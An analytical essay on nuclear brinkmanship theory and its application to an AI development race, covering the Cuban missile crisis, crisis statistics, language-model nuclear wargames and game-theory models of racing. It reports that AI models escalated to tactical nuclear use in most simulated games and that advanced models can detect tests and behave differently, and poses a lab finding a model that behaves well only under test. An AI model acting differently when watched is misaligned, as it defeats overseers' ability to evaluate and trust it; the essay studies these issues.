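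These payoffs can be converted into resolve with Powell's formula, which here becomes 2/(1 + *C*).

| Cost of disaster (*C*) | Resolve | Chance that one side is at least this resolved | Chance that both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| 1.8 | 71% | 18% | 3% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

If Soviet leaders really decided to concede on 22 October, the model implies that their *C* was about 4.3. By the last two days, only sides with a *C* below 1.8 would still be holding out. Dixit and colleagues infer that either both governments were very hard-line or both underestimated the danger until the final weekend.

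In the model, the chance of disaster is nearly 50 percent on the last Saturday and nearly 60 percent over the whole crisis. Both figures assume that neither side has ended the crisis by then. The risk as estimated on 16 October would have been much lower, because most pairs of governments in the model settle long before that Saturday.

Dixit and colleagues describe their inputs as informed guesses, and several are open to doubt. In their model of the Cuban crisis, even the most fearful government considers nuclear war only ten times as bad as losing the dispute. This gives every government a resolve of at least 18 percent, whereas half of all states in Powell's base case have a resolve of 10 percent or less. One government in ten in the Cuban model would prefer nuclear war to conceding. The paper reports similar results when the upper limit on *C* is anywhere from 5 to 20, but even a limit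 of 20 gives the typical government a resolve of 18 percent. Also, only the Americans were playing in the first six rounds, because Khrushchev did not yet know that they had found his missiles.

### Reluctant leaders

Kennedy and Khrushchev both acted cautiously in the Cuban missile crisis. In the second week, Kennedy kept choosing the mildest option his advisers discussed, and Khrushchev ordered the ships carrying his most sensitive cargo to stop or turn back. Betts and Trachtenberg treat this kind of caution as evidence against the theory of brinkmanship, whereas Powell expects states to raise the danger reluctantly.

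Kennedy's conduct fits Powell's description. He kept the blockade in place as the danger grew, and by Saturday the Americans were planning an air strike for early the next week. But if both bold and cautious leaders fit the theory, their behaviour alone cannot test it, so the important evidence concerns why Khrushchev gave way.

*Threading the Needle* attributes Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles mainly to the threat of a conventional attack. When Soviet leaders met on 28 October, they heard their ambassador's report that American preparations were advancing rapidly and the generals were "itching for a fight." Soviet intelligence also expected Kennedy to give a major speech that morning, which they feared would announce an attack. American forces would probably have destroyed the missiles, and Khrushchev had already dismissed the idea of retaliating against Berlin. He could then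 either withdraw or defend Cuba with tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use.

This explanation overlaps with brinkmanship. An invasion was frightening partly because it could have led to nuclear war, and it frightened Kennedy too. He expected the Soviets to respond by seizing Berlin, which he thought would leave him no choice but to use nuclear weapons. By Saturday he was prepared to accept the public trade over Turkey if nothing else worked. Both leaders were near the limit of the risk they would accept, and Khrushchev happened to yield first. He also got the American missiles out of Turkey, so the crisis did not end in the clear victory assumed in the model.

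### Whether wars begin by accident

A threat that leaves something to chance is frightening only if governments can stumble into a war they did not choose. The standard example is the summer of 1914, when military timetables supposedly dragged Europe into the First World War. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article of the same name, revisits this example. Trachtenberg had argued in 1990 that there was little evidence for it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to keep the peace after weeks of strain, but he had not lost control. Trachtenberg called his decision "an abdication of control."

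Trachtenberg also thought that the theory of inadvertent war relied to an extraordinary degree on the single case of 1914. Other scholars dispute his interpretation of that case. Even if he is right, a rival has reason to fear a leader who might give up in exhaustion. But this danger depends on the leader's state of mind, as in Pauly and McDermott's account, so better radar would not reduce it.

The Cuban missile crisis involved accidents, which the 1914 crisis may not have, but it did not lead to war. Each time something went wrong, somebody chose restraint. Khrushchev only protested about the bombers, Kennedy did not retaliate for the lost spy plane, and the submarine captain changed his mind. It is hard to know how lucky this was, because restraint is the most likely outcome whether the risk of war is 1 percent or 30 percent.

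Even a long run of peaceful endings is weak evidence that nuclear crises carry little risk. If 20 crises each carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, there would still be a 36 percent chance that none of them led to one. With a 10 percent risk the chance is 12 percent, and with a 20 percent risk it is about 1 percent. The peaceful record since 1945 therefore makes it unlikely that the average crisis was as dangerous as Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis was, but it does not rule out one or two crises that dangerous.

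### Does the larger arsenal win?

The best-known statistical study of the subject also covers twenty crises. In it, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) tried to combine two rival explanations of who wins, the size of the arsenals and the balance of resolve. He argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a war and will therefore run more risk. This fits Powell's formula, in which a smaller loss from disaster means greater resolve.

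According to South Asian Voices, a website on security in the region, Kroenig's data cover 20 crises from 1945 to 2001, four of them in South Asia. He divides the crises into 52 dyads, or pairings of opposing states, and estimates how nuclear superiority affects a state's probability of winning, while allowing for conventional strength, second-strike forces and the stakes. In his later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reports that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

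Higgins et al. reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found this result extremely fragile, because it depended on how Kroenig classified particular cases and which statistical model he used. His estimates were also much less certain than they appeared. A small sample makes such problems likely. Dyads from the same crisis also share much of their history, so 52 of them contain less information than 52 separate crises would. Higgins et al. attach more importance to an assured second-strike force than to nuclear superiority.

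The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them to punish a defiant opponent would do too much harm to the state that made the threat.

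The two findings conflict less than the debate over them suggests, because the studies count different things as success. Khrushchev's demands over Berlin are an example. In 1958 and again in 1961, he told the Western powers to leave West Berlin, confident that no Western statesman would be stupid enough to start a nuclear war over the city. In July 1961 Kennedy publicly promised to defend it. Within ten days Khrushchev told his allies, "War is possible. They can unleash it." He dropped the ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its goal, as Kroenig would expect, and a nuclear state's demand failed, as Sechser and Fuhrmann would expect. Nuclear superiority may help a state keep what it has without helping it take something new.

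*Threading the Needle* also credits American superiority with the outcome over Berlin, because the Soviet Union could not yet be sure of devastating the United States after an American first strike. Cuba is harder to explain this way, because the balance of weapons had changed little since the Berlin crisis a year before, yet Kennedy was still willing to make concessions to reach a settlement. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) argues that Kennedy came to see superiority as useless during the Cuban crisis. It also argues that the case for superiority confuses deterring an attack with extracting a concession, two aims that require different weapons and different degrees of resolve.

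### Disputes that never become crises

A deeper problem with crisis statistics is that governments choose which disputes to fight over. Suppose that a state with nuclear superiority has 100 disputes with an inferior rival. In 80 of them, the rival cares little and gives way before a crisis can start. In the other 20, the rival cares a great deal, resists, and wins half the time. The superior state therefore prevails in 90 of the 100 disputes. A researcher who studies only the crises will see 20 cases, with 10 wins for each side, and conclude that superiority makes no difference.

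Resolve is even harder to study than superiority because nobody can count it. If researchers infer it from which side held out longer, the claim that the more resolved side wins becomes true by definition. If they use the apparent stakes instead, they miss differences in how much each government fears war. Brinkmanship theory also implies that crises occur mostly when the balance of resolve is unclear. Khrushchev probably would not have sent missiles to Cuba if he had known how Kennedy would react. In most recorded crises, then, even the participants struggled to tell who was more resolved, and historians may have the same difficulty.

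### Four kinds of crisis

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald suggest that the results are also mixed because researchers have been averaging over crises that work differently. They classify crises by whether either side has much to gain from using nuclear weapons first, and by how well leaders can control escalation.

| Kind of crisis | Reason to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | What mostly decides the outcome | Example |
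|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Conventional strength | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Conventional strength, then nuclear strength as the fighting escalates | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Balance of resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Nuclear strength | A possible war between the United States and North Korea |

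In this scheme, brinkmanship requires that both sides can retaliate after a first strike and that leaders have poor control over events. The Cuban missile crisis qualifies because neither side expected to escape devastation by striking first, and events were hard to manage because of submarines, stray aircraft and official messages that took about six hours to pass between Washington and Moscow. Bell and Macdonald expect brinkmanship crises to be less common than the safer stability-instability kind, since leaders will enter them only over important interests. A large data set could therefore show little sign of brinkmanship even if brinkmanship decided the most dangerous crises.

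Actual crises fit these categories less neatly. States partly choose how much control they have, because they practise brinkmanship by loosening it. Leaders may also misjudge which kind of crisis they are in, as Ellsberg did when he assumed that Washington had events under control.

### India and Pakistan

Two confrontations between India and Pakistan show how much the outcome of a nuclear crisis can depend on conventional forces. In the spring of 1999, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India sent infantry and later aircraft to retake the posts, but forbade its pilots to cross the line for fear of escalation. By early July, Indian troops had recaptured key heights, and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

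In December 2001 militants attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised more than 500,000 troops for eight months and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects and stop helping insurgents in Kashmir. Pakistan handed over nobody, and its promises on the insurgents had little effect. *Threading the Needle* points out that the nuclear balance was the same as in 1999 and argues that resolve was similar too, since both crises concerned Kashmir. It attributes the different outcomes to India's military options. In 1999 India could win by fighting on its own side of the Line of Control, but in 2002 it could not defeat Pakistan without a long and dangerous war.

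The comparison is good evidence that nuclear superiority does not fully explain the outcomes, but weaker evidence against resolve as an explanation. For Pakistan, withdrawing from a few mountain posts was a smaller concession than abandoning a long-standing policy and extraditing suspects under threat. It may have been willing to run more risk in 2002 because it had more to lose by submitting. Nuclear danger also limited how India could fight in both crises, as the trade-off between power and risk would suggest.

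In crises between nuclear powers, *Threading the Needle* counts 13 demands that relied at least partly on a threat of limited conventional success. Only five worked, and all five came from states that had both a usable limited option and a strong second-strike force. However, the author had to judge which options counted as usable, and knowing that a threat succeeded makes it easier to call the option usable.

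By May 2025 India had more options than in 2002. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets inside Pakistan from the air without sending in an army. The two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Fear of nuclear escalation may have kept the fighting short, but American diplomacy or each side's belief that it had done enough to claim success may also explain it.

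### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia has accompanied its invasion of Ukraine with repeated nuclear warnings to the West. The contributors to the 2023 roundtable disagreed about what these warnings had achieved. Joshua Rovner raised the possibility that such threats neither give leverage nor cause escalation. Janice Gross Stein stressed that Washington had not responded with nuclear threats of its own. Washington had warned Moscow that any use of a tactical nuclear weapon would bring a severe conventional response, a threat that a government can carry out deliberately.

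Pauly and McDermott replied that the war in Ukraine had settled into a painful equilibrium. NATO had not intervened directly, Russia had not attacked NATO territory, and Western weapons kept arriving. They suggested that Russia might be bad at leaving things to chance, that pragmatic leaders might be better at Chicken than theorists had assumed, or that luck might have played a bigger role than people like to admit.

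The pattern is at least consistent with a difference between deterrence and compellence. Russia has succeeded if its aim was to keep NATO troops out of the war, although NATO governments had other good reasons to stay out. If it also wanted to stop the supply of weapons, its threats failed for years. *Threading the Needle* treated the demands Russia and the United States had made of each other as unresolved in 2025, but noted that American officials then seemed willing to accept a ceasefire closer to Russia's terms. Such a concession would not show that nuclear risk had worked, because Russia was also gaining ground by conventional means and Western governments were tired of paying for the war.

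Brinkmanship theory also suggests that warnings alone will achieve little, since talk does not in itself raise the risk of war. Western governments could see that Moscow was avoiding a direct clash with NATO.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Researchers can now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to rerun imaginary crises with different leaders, which historians cannot do with real ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

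On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental. Some scenarios had a deadline after which the leading side won.

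| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated lesser moves by GPT-5.2 to that level. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions within two weeks in the Cuban missile crisis.

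The rules explain some of this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne finds that willingness to escalate brought success, but the scoring made that likely. Mutual destruction also required both sides to launch everything on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win. In a real contest between secure second-strike forces, both sides would consider a full launch by either one worse than losing. The game lacks this shared disaster, which brinkmanship requires.

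In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held more nuclear weapons than its opponents but lost every time, because they learned that it would not use them. When a deadline made defeat certain unless it escalated, it escalated sharply and usually won. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not fully explain the change. Still, a rival who had inferred GPT-5.2's limits from its earlier restraint would have been badly wrong, which resembles the mistake of judging a state's resolve from the point at which it once backed down.

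The simulations are much weaker evidence about governments. The models learned from text that includes Schelling and the Cold War strategists, so their reasoning about credibility and reputation may repeat the theory under test. They also don't face the destruction that governments risk in a nuclear crisis. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and recommends comparing the models with known patterns of human reasoning before anyone relies on them.

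Other experiments suggest that the models do not have a stable level of resolve to measure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. When the researchers put the same escalation question to the same model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Even at 8 percent, a model would be more than 90 percent likely to make such a choice at least once in 30 independent decisions, roughly the number in one of Payne's games.

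The language a model reasons in can also affect its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike against an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt otherwise. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

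## Whether an AI race has the structure of brinkmanship

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Their subjects include deterrence, inspections, the regulation of power stations and the scientists who foresaw the atomic bomb. Researchers repeatedly note that AI differs from nuclear weapons in the same ways: it is software with many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did of the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, because finding out why a nuclear idea fails for AI teaches something too.

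The case for treating an AI race as brinkmanship rests on four premises.

1. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could be a disaster that every rival ranks below losing the race.
2. Staying ahead means accepting a higher chance of that disaster, because testing and restraint cost time or power.
3. Each rival can see roughly how much risk the other is running.
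4. A rival gains when the other slows down or stops for fear of disaster.

An AI race has the structure of brinkmanship only if it meets Powell's two conditions, that some outcome is worse than giving in and that developers can take steps that make this outcome more likely. Rivals must also be able to see the danger, and making a rival retreat must be worthwhile. If these conditions hold, each developer can frighten the other by continuing, and the one more tolerant of disaster may have an advantage.

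### Is disaster worse than losing?

An AI that nobody could control would threaten its developer as much as anyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats loss of control as a harm that all states share and that can exceed anything a state could gain by winning. A state that lost to a rival's well-behaved AI would be weaker but might still enjoy some of the AI's benefits.

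Some people may rank the outcomes differently. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, when the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

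But a person who accepts a 20 percent risk of disaster to avoid defeat may still think disaster much worse than defeat. That person has high resolve, which is compatible with brinkmanship. The premise that disaster is worse than defeat fails only for someone who would choose certain disaster over defeat, and no amount of danger would make such a person yield. A government that expected permanent totalitarian rule by its enemy might come close to this view. A company seems to have less reason to hold it if the winner would be another company in the same country.

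The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different doubt in an August 2019 interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He argued that AI has no counterpart to mutual assured destruction, because a nuclear strike harms the attacker only if the victim retaliates, whereas a misaligned AI harms whoever releases it. This is a good reason to expect that nobody will release a misaligned AI on purpose. But brinkmanship depends on disasters that nobody chooses, so in this respect AI accidents resemble it more than they resemble a deliberate nuclear exchange.

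### Does staying ahead cost safety?

Developers who test a model for longer release it later. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing involves being willing to trade some safety for a competitive advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people.) In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

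The strongest counterargument is that a lead can give a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let it pause for extra safety work when the danger was greatest. A country that slowed down too early would have no lead left when it needed to pause.

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it up by taking time for precautions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American administration would, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment. Building the lead may also provoke rivals to hurry. Even so, Aschenbrenner's argument shows that greater speed does not always mean greater danger. Skipping six months of extra testing is a large gamble if the testing would cut the risk of disaster from 10 percent to 5,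 but it adds little danger if the testing would cut the risk only to 9.9 percent.

### Can rivals see the danger?

AI developers can learn a good deal about one another by reading published test results and trying released models. Governments can also photograph large data centres from space or use spies.

These observations are better evidence of speed than of danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two laboratories with the same number of chips may be running very different risks. A laboratory may not even know its own risk, because advanced models can often detect a test and sometimes behave differently because of it.

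Brinkmanship does not require exact estimates of the risk. Kennedy's estimate of the danger during the Cuban missile crisis was at least twenty times Ellsberg's. A rival mainly needs to know that the danger will continue while both sides press on and will fall if one gives way. Both governments could understand this about the blockade of Cuba. AI developers may disagree even about this, because each may trust itself more than its rival and believe that its own success would make the world safer.

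### What is a rival's retreat worth?

If one developer pauses, the other has a better chance of finishing first. Roussel and colleagues call it Subversion when the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that American laboratories and policymakers have a similar fear of being overtaken by China.

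It is less clear what the winner of an AI race would gain. An essay in Lawfare objects that the word "race" makes readers assume a finish line. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* questions the value of building AGI first and then standing by while rivals catch up. Rivals may still want a temporary lead, because it could bring customers, investment or military power. But a developer that expected only a brief advantage would have less reason to risk disaster for it.

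A driver who swerves in a game of Chicken avoids the crash, but a developer that stops may still suffer a disaster if its rival carries on. Whether the race is a game of Chicken therefore depends on how much less likely a disaster is when one developer races than when both do. In the table below, each developer gains 10 if it wins without a disaster, loses 10 if its rival does, and loses 190 if there is a disaster. If both pause, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

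| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from pausing while the rival races | Payoff if both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 6 | −13.6 | −9.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2% | 10% | 6 | −13.6 | −19 | Chicken |
| 8% | 10% | −6 | −24.4 | −19 | Stag Hunt |

In the middle row, the race is Chicken because a single developer can proceed fairly safely while two in close competition cannot. Each wants to be the one that continues, but would rather stop than have both continue. In the bottom row, neither wants to race unless the other does, so reassurance could end the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that many developers were asking for restraint on everyone. They sound more like players of a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma than of Chicken, where each player would want only the rival to stop.

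### Grace's case against the arms race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that developers have less reason to race than they suppose. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race. Each player can build weapons at a cost of 1, and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 from it. Building is always the better choice, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose 10 in a disaster instead. The expected payoffs become:

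| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Player builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so this is a Stag Hunt. With the other numbers unchanged, the game would be an arms race again if the chance of disaster were below 45 percent, and nobody would want to build if it were above 90 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, similarly concludes that states face a problem of trust in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable.

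Grace's game never becomes Chicken, because a player loses 10 whether its rival wins or disaster strikes. A player whose rival builds therefore has almost nothing to lose by building too, whereas brinkmanship requires disaster to be clearly worse than losing.

In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace wrote that somebody can always win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that another, Bob, might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

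Companies plainly are racing, but Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without having a good reason to. Several cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Their haste is not evidence of treasure. But a city still has to worry about its neighbour's horse if the soldiers inside would attack everyone. Grace's argument is a strong one against treating racing as the automatic choice, but it does not rule out brinkmanship, because in Chicken, too, racing is a mistake unless the rival stops.

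### When conceding is the better move

Grace also describes a case in which a developer should give up the race even though its rival is going as fast as it can. An unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the developer puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. On Grace's figures, the developer should put everything into safety, because an unsafe victory would be worth less than the rival's safer one. Grace calls the model flawed and uses it to show that intuition is a poor guide to whether racing is worthwhile.

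Participants in the online discussion *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) debated the same question, and one compared the race to a dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay but only the higher one gets the dollar. Each keeps bidding to avoid losing what they have already offered. Rivals in an AI race might likewise keep accepting a bit more risk until they had abandoned all caution.

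Another participant imagined two teams that had raised their risks of disaster to 98 and 99 percent. The team at 99 percent could commit to not building the AI. Its rival would no longer need to hurry and might finish with a risk of about 1 percent. The team that withdrew would almost certainly lose to a careful rival, which is much better than almost certainly causing a disaster. The first participant agreed that backing down could make sense, but said the contest would then resemble Chicken, because each team would want the other to back down first.

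Conceding helps only if the rival uses the extra time to be careful. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if a developer carries on and wins, and *q* the risk if it withdraws and its rival finishes alone. With *w*, *s* and *d* as the values of winning, submitting and disaster in Powell's formula, withdrawing is better if

−(1 − *q*)*s* − *qd* > (1 − *r*)*w* − *rd*,

which rearranges to

*r* > *R* + *q*(1 − *R*),

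where *R* is the developer's resolve. If *R* is 10 percent and the rival would finish without any risk, the developer should withdraw once its own risk exceeds 10 percent. If the rival would still run a 10 percent risk, the threshold rises to 19 percent, and if the rival would run a 50 percent risk, it rises to 55.

In a nuclear crisis, *q* is close to zero because the danger mostly ends when one side gives way. At the other extreme, the rival would be just as dangerous if it continued alone, so *q* equals *r*. Withdrawing is then never better, however terrible the disaster, because it does not make the disaster any less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument, in which a catastrophe that strikes winner and loser alike cancels out of the decision to race. An article for the Lowy Institute calls this situation the "suicide region", where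 Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear each other's success more. The 2019 reply offers a way out, but only for a developer that expects its rival to slow down.

### Pressure or by-product

A government practising brinkmanship wants its rival to fear the danger, whereas an AI developer usually wants speed and creates danger as a by-product. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine removing the danger. Without a risk of war, the blockade of Cuba would have put far less pressure on Khrushchev to remove the missiles already there. But a developer that found a way to build AI just as quickly with no risk would welcome it, and its rivals would have even more reason to fear losing the race.

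A nuclear crisis ends when one side yields, so each side has to influence the other. An AI race can also be won by finishing first, which doesn't require the rival to yield or be afraid. The rival may not even know it is in a race. Rendall and colleagues think this is realistic, because China does not yet appear to be racing to build AI far more capable than people. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

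Another difference is when the danger arises. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's objection that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a dangerous AI and "firing" it may be the same act. If most of the danger arrives with the finished system, two developers can't raise the risk gradually and watch for signs of fear, as governments can in a crisis.

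Developers could still use the danger to put pressure on their rivals. One might announce that it would skip its safety tests unless its rivals joined a pause. It might also commit itself to a release date regardless of what its tests found, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

States might also coerce each other in ways that do not depend on misaligned AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government could deliberately carry out a cyberattack without destroying itself, so the threat need not leave anything to chance. But bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear crisis. That could be brinkmanship in the original sense, with both sides risking nuclear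 war in a dispute over AI.

### Nerve or disbelief

American and Soviet leaders could disagree about how likely nuclear war was, but they had seen what the weapons did to cities. AI developers disagree about whether there is a serious danger at all. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and the rest thought them less likely.

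This makes a developer's resolve hard to judge from its behaviour. Suppose one company would accept a 5 percent risk of disaster in return for certain victory and believes the real risk is 1 percent. Another would accept 8 percent and believes the real risk is 10 percent. The second company has more resolve, but it stops while the first presses on, and the first may be doing so only because it underestimates the danger.

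The best way to stop a developer may depend on whether it doubts the danger or accepts it. A developer that doubts the danger will not yield to a rival who tries to frighten it, but good evidence might change its mind. One that already believes in the danger and accepts it has less to learn from such evidence. It might stop if its rivals agreed to stop too, or if losing the race would harm it less.

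A developer that doesn't believe its system is dangerous can also decide the outcome without any contest. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer makes the choice for everyone. Suppose five developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 percent, even if none would knowingly take the risk.

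### Two laboratories, six months apart

Suppose that laboratory A is six months ahead of laboratory B. While testing its newest model, A finds signs that the model behaves well only when it detects a test. A could investigate and stay ahead if finding the cause took less than six months, but it expects the work to take eight. It thinks that finishing the model without this work would carry a 15 percent risk of disaster.

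A would be cutting corners if it decided that the sign was probably a false alarm, told nobody and kept to its schedule. It might be worried about revenue or investors' reaction to a delay. A's plan would not rely on B's fear of disaster. A would prefer B not to know about the sign, because B could tell customers or regulators.

The decision would become a contest of nerve if B knew about the sign, or had found the same one in its own model, and both laboratories took it seriously. Each would also have to believe that if one of them stopped, the other would have time to investigate. A might then carry on for another month, hoping that B would stop first, while B did the same.

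Concealing the warning sign would suggest that A is not engaged in brinkmanship, because a laboratory that wants to frighten its rival needs the rival to see the danger. Publishing it is less conclusive, since A may want to help others avoid the danger. A's behaviour after B stops would be stronger evidence. If A had been holding out for B's retreat, it would have what it wanted and could begin the investigation, whereas if it had been putting off the investigation to bring in revenue, it would probably keep going.

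A might also continue because it distrusts B. Suppose A's resolve is 10 percent and it is sure to win if it continues. If it expects B to investigate carefully and finish with a 2 percent risk, the formula gives a threshold of about 12 percent, so A should withdraw. If it expects B to rush ahead with a 10 percent risk, the threshold is 19 percent and A should continue, even though its resolve and the warning sign are the same.

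An outsider who saw A continue could easily mistake this distrust for nerve, but B should respond differently to each. If A is racing out of distrust, B can make it safe for A to stop by showing that it will be careful. In a contest of nerve, the same caution could persuade A that B is about to give way and encourage A to hold out, as the gentle American blockade encouraged Khrushchev.

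## What models of an AI race say about tolerance for disaster

Whether a laboratory should drop out of an AI race depends on how much risk it would accept and how dangerous its rival would be if it left. Formal models of AI races differ in their assumptions about that rival, and therefore on whether tolerance for disaster helps a developer. It is an advantage in some models and makes no difference in others. In still others, the developer that fears disaster most is the quickest to take the risk.

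*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. A less expected result is that the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other. Roussel and colleagues note that the harm from disaster in this model could not exceed the value of winning. Later models dropped that limit.

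*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whatever strategy is doing well. In a short race where unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast as safe ones, everyone would be better off developing safely once the chance that unsafe work ends in disaster passes 33 percent. But unsafe developers still take over the population as long as that chance is below 78 percent.

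### When the cost of disaster cancels out

Most people would expect a terrible enough disaster to deter anyone from racing. The finance researcher David Tan argues otherwise in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper of 2025 revised in 2026. Two states are close to building AGI. The first to deploy it becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a value of *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are

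leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better than following when

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

and *D* does not appear in this condition at all.

Let *I* be 1, *π* be 0.8, *D* be 100 and *S* be 0, so that the winner takes everything. Each state then prefers leading to following if the system's value, *V*, is more than 1.25. But the leader's expected payoff from deploying, 0.8*V* − 20 − 1, is positive only if *V* is more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. At a value of 10, for example, the leader expects −13 and the follower −20, so each state would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

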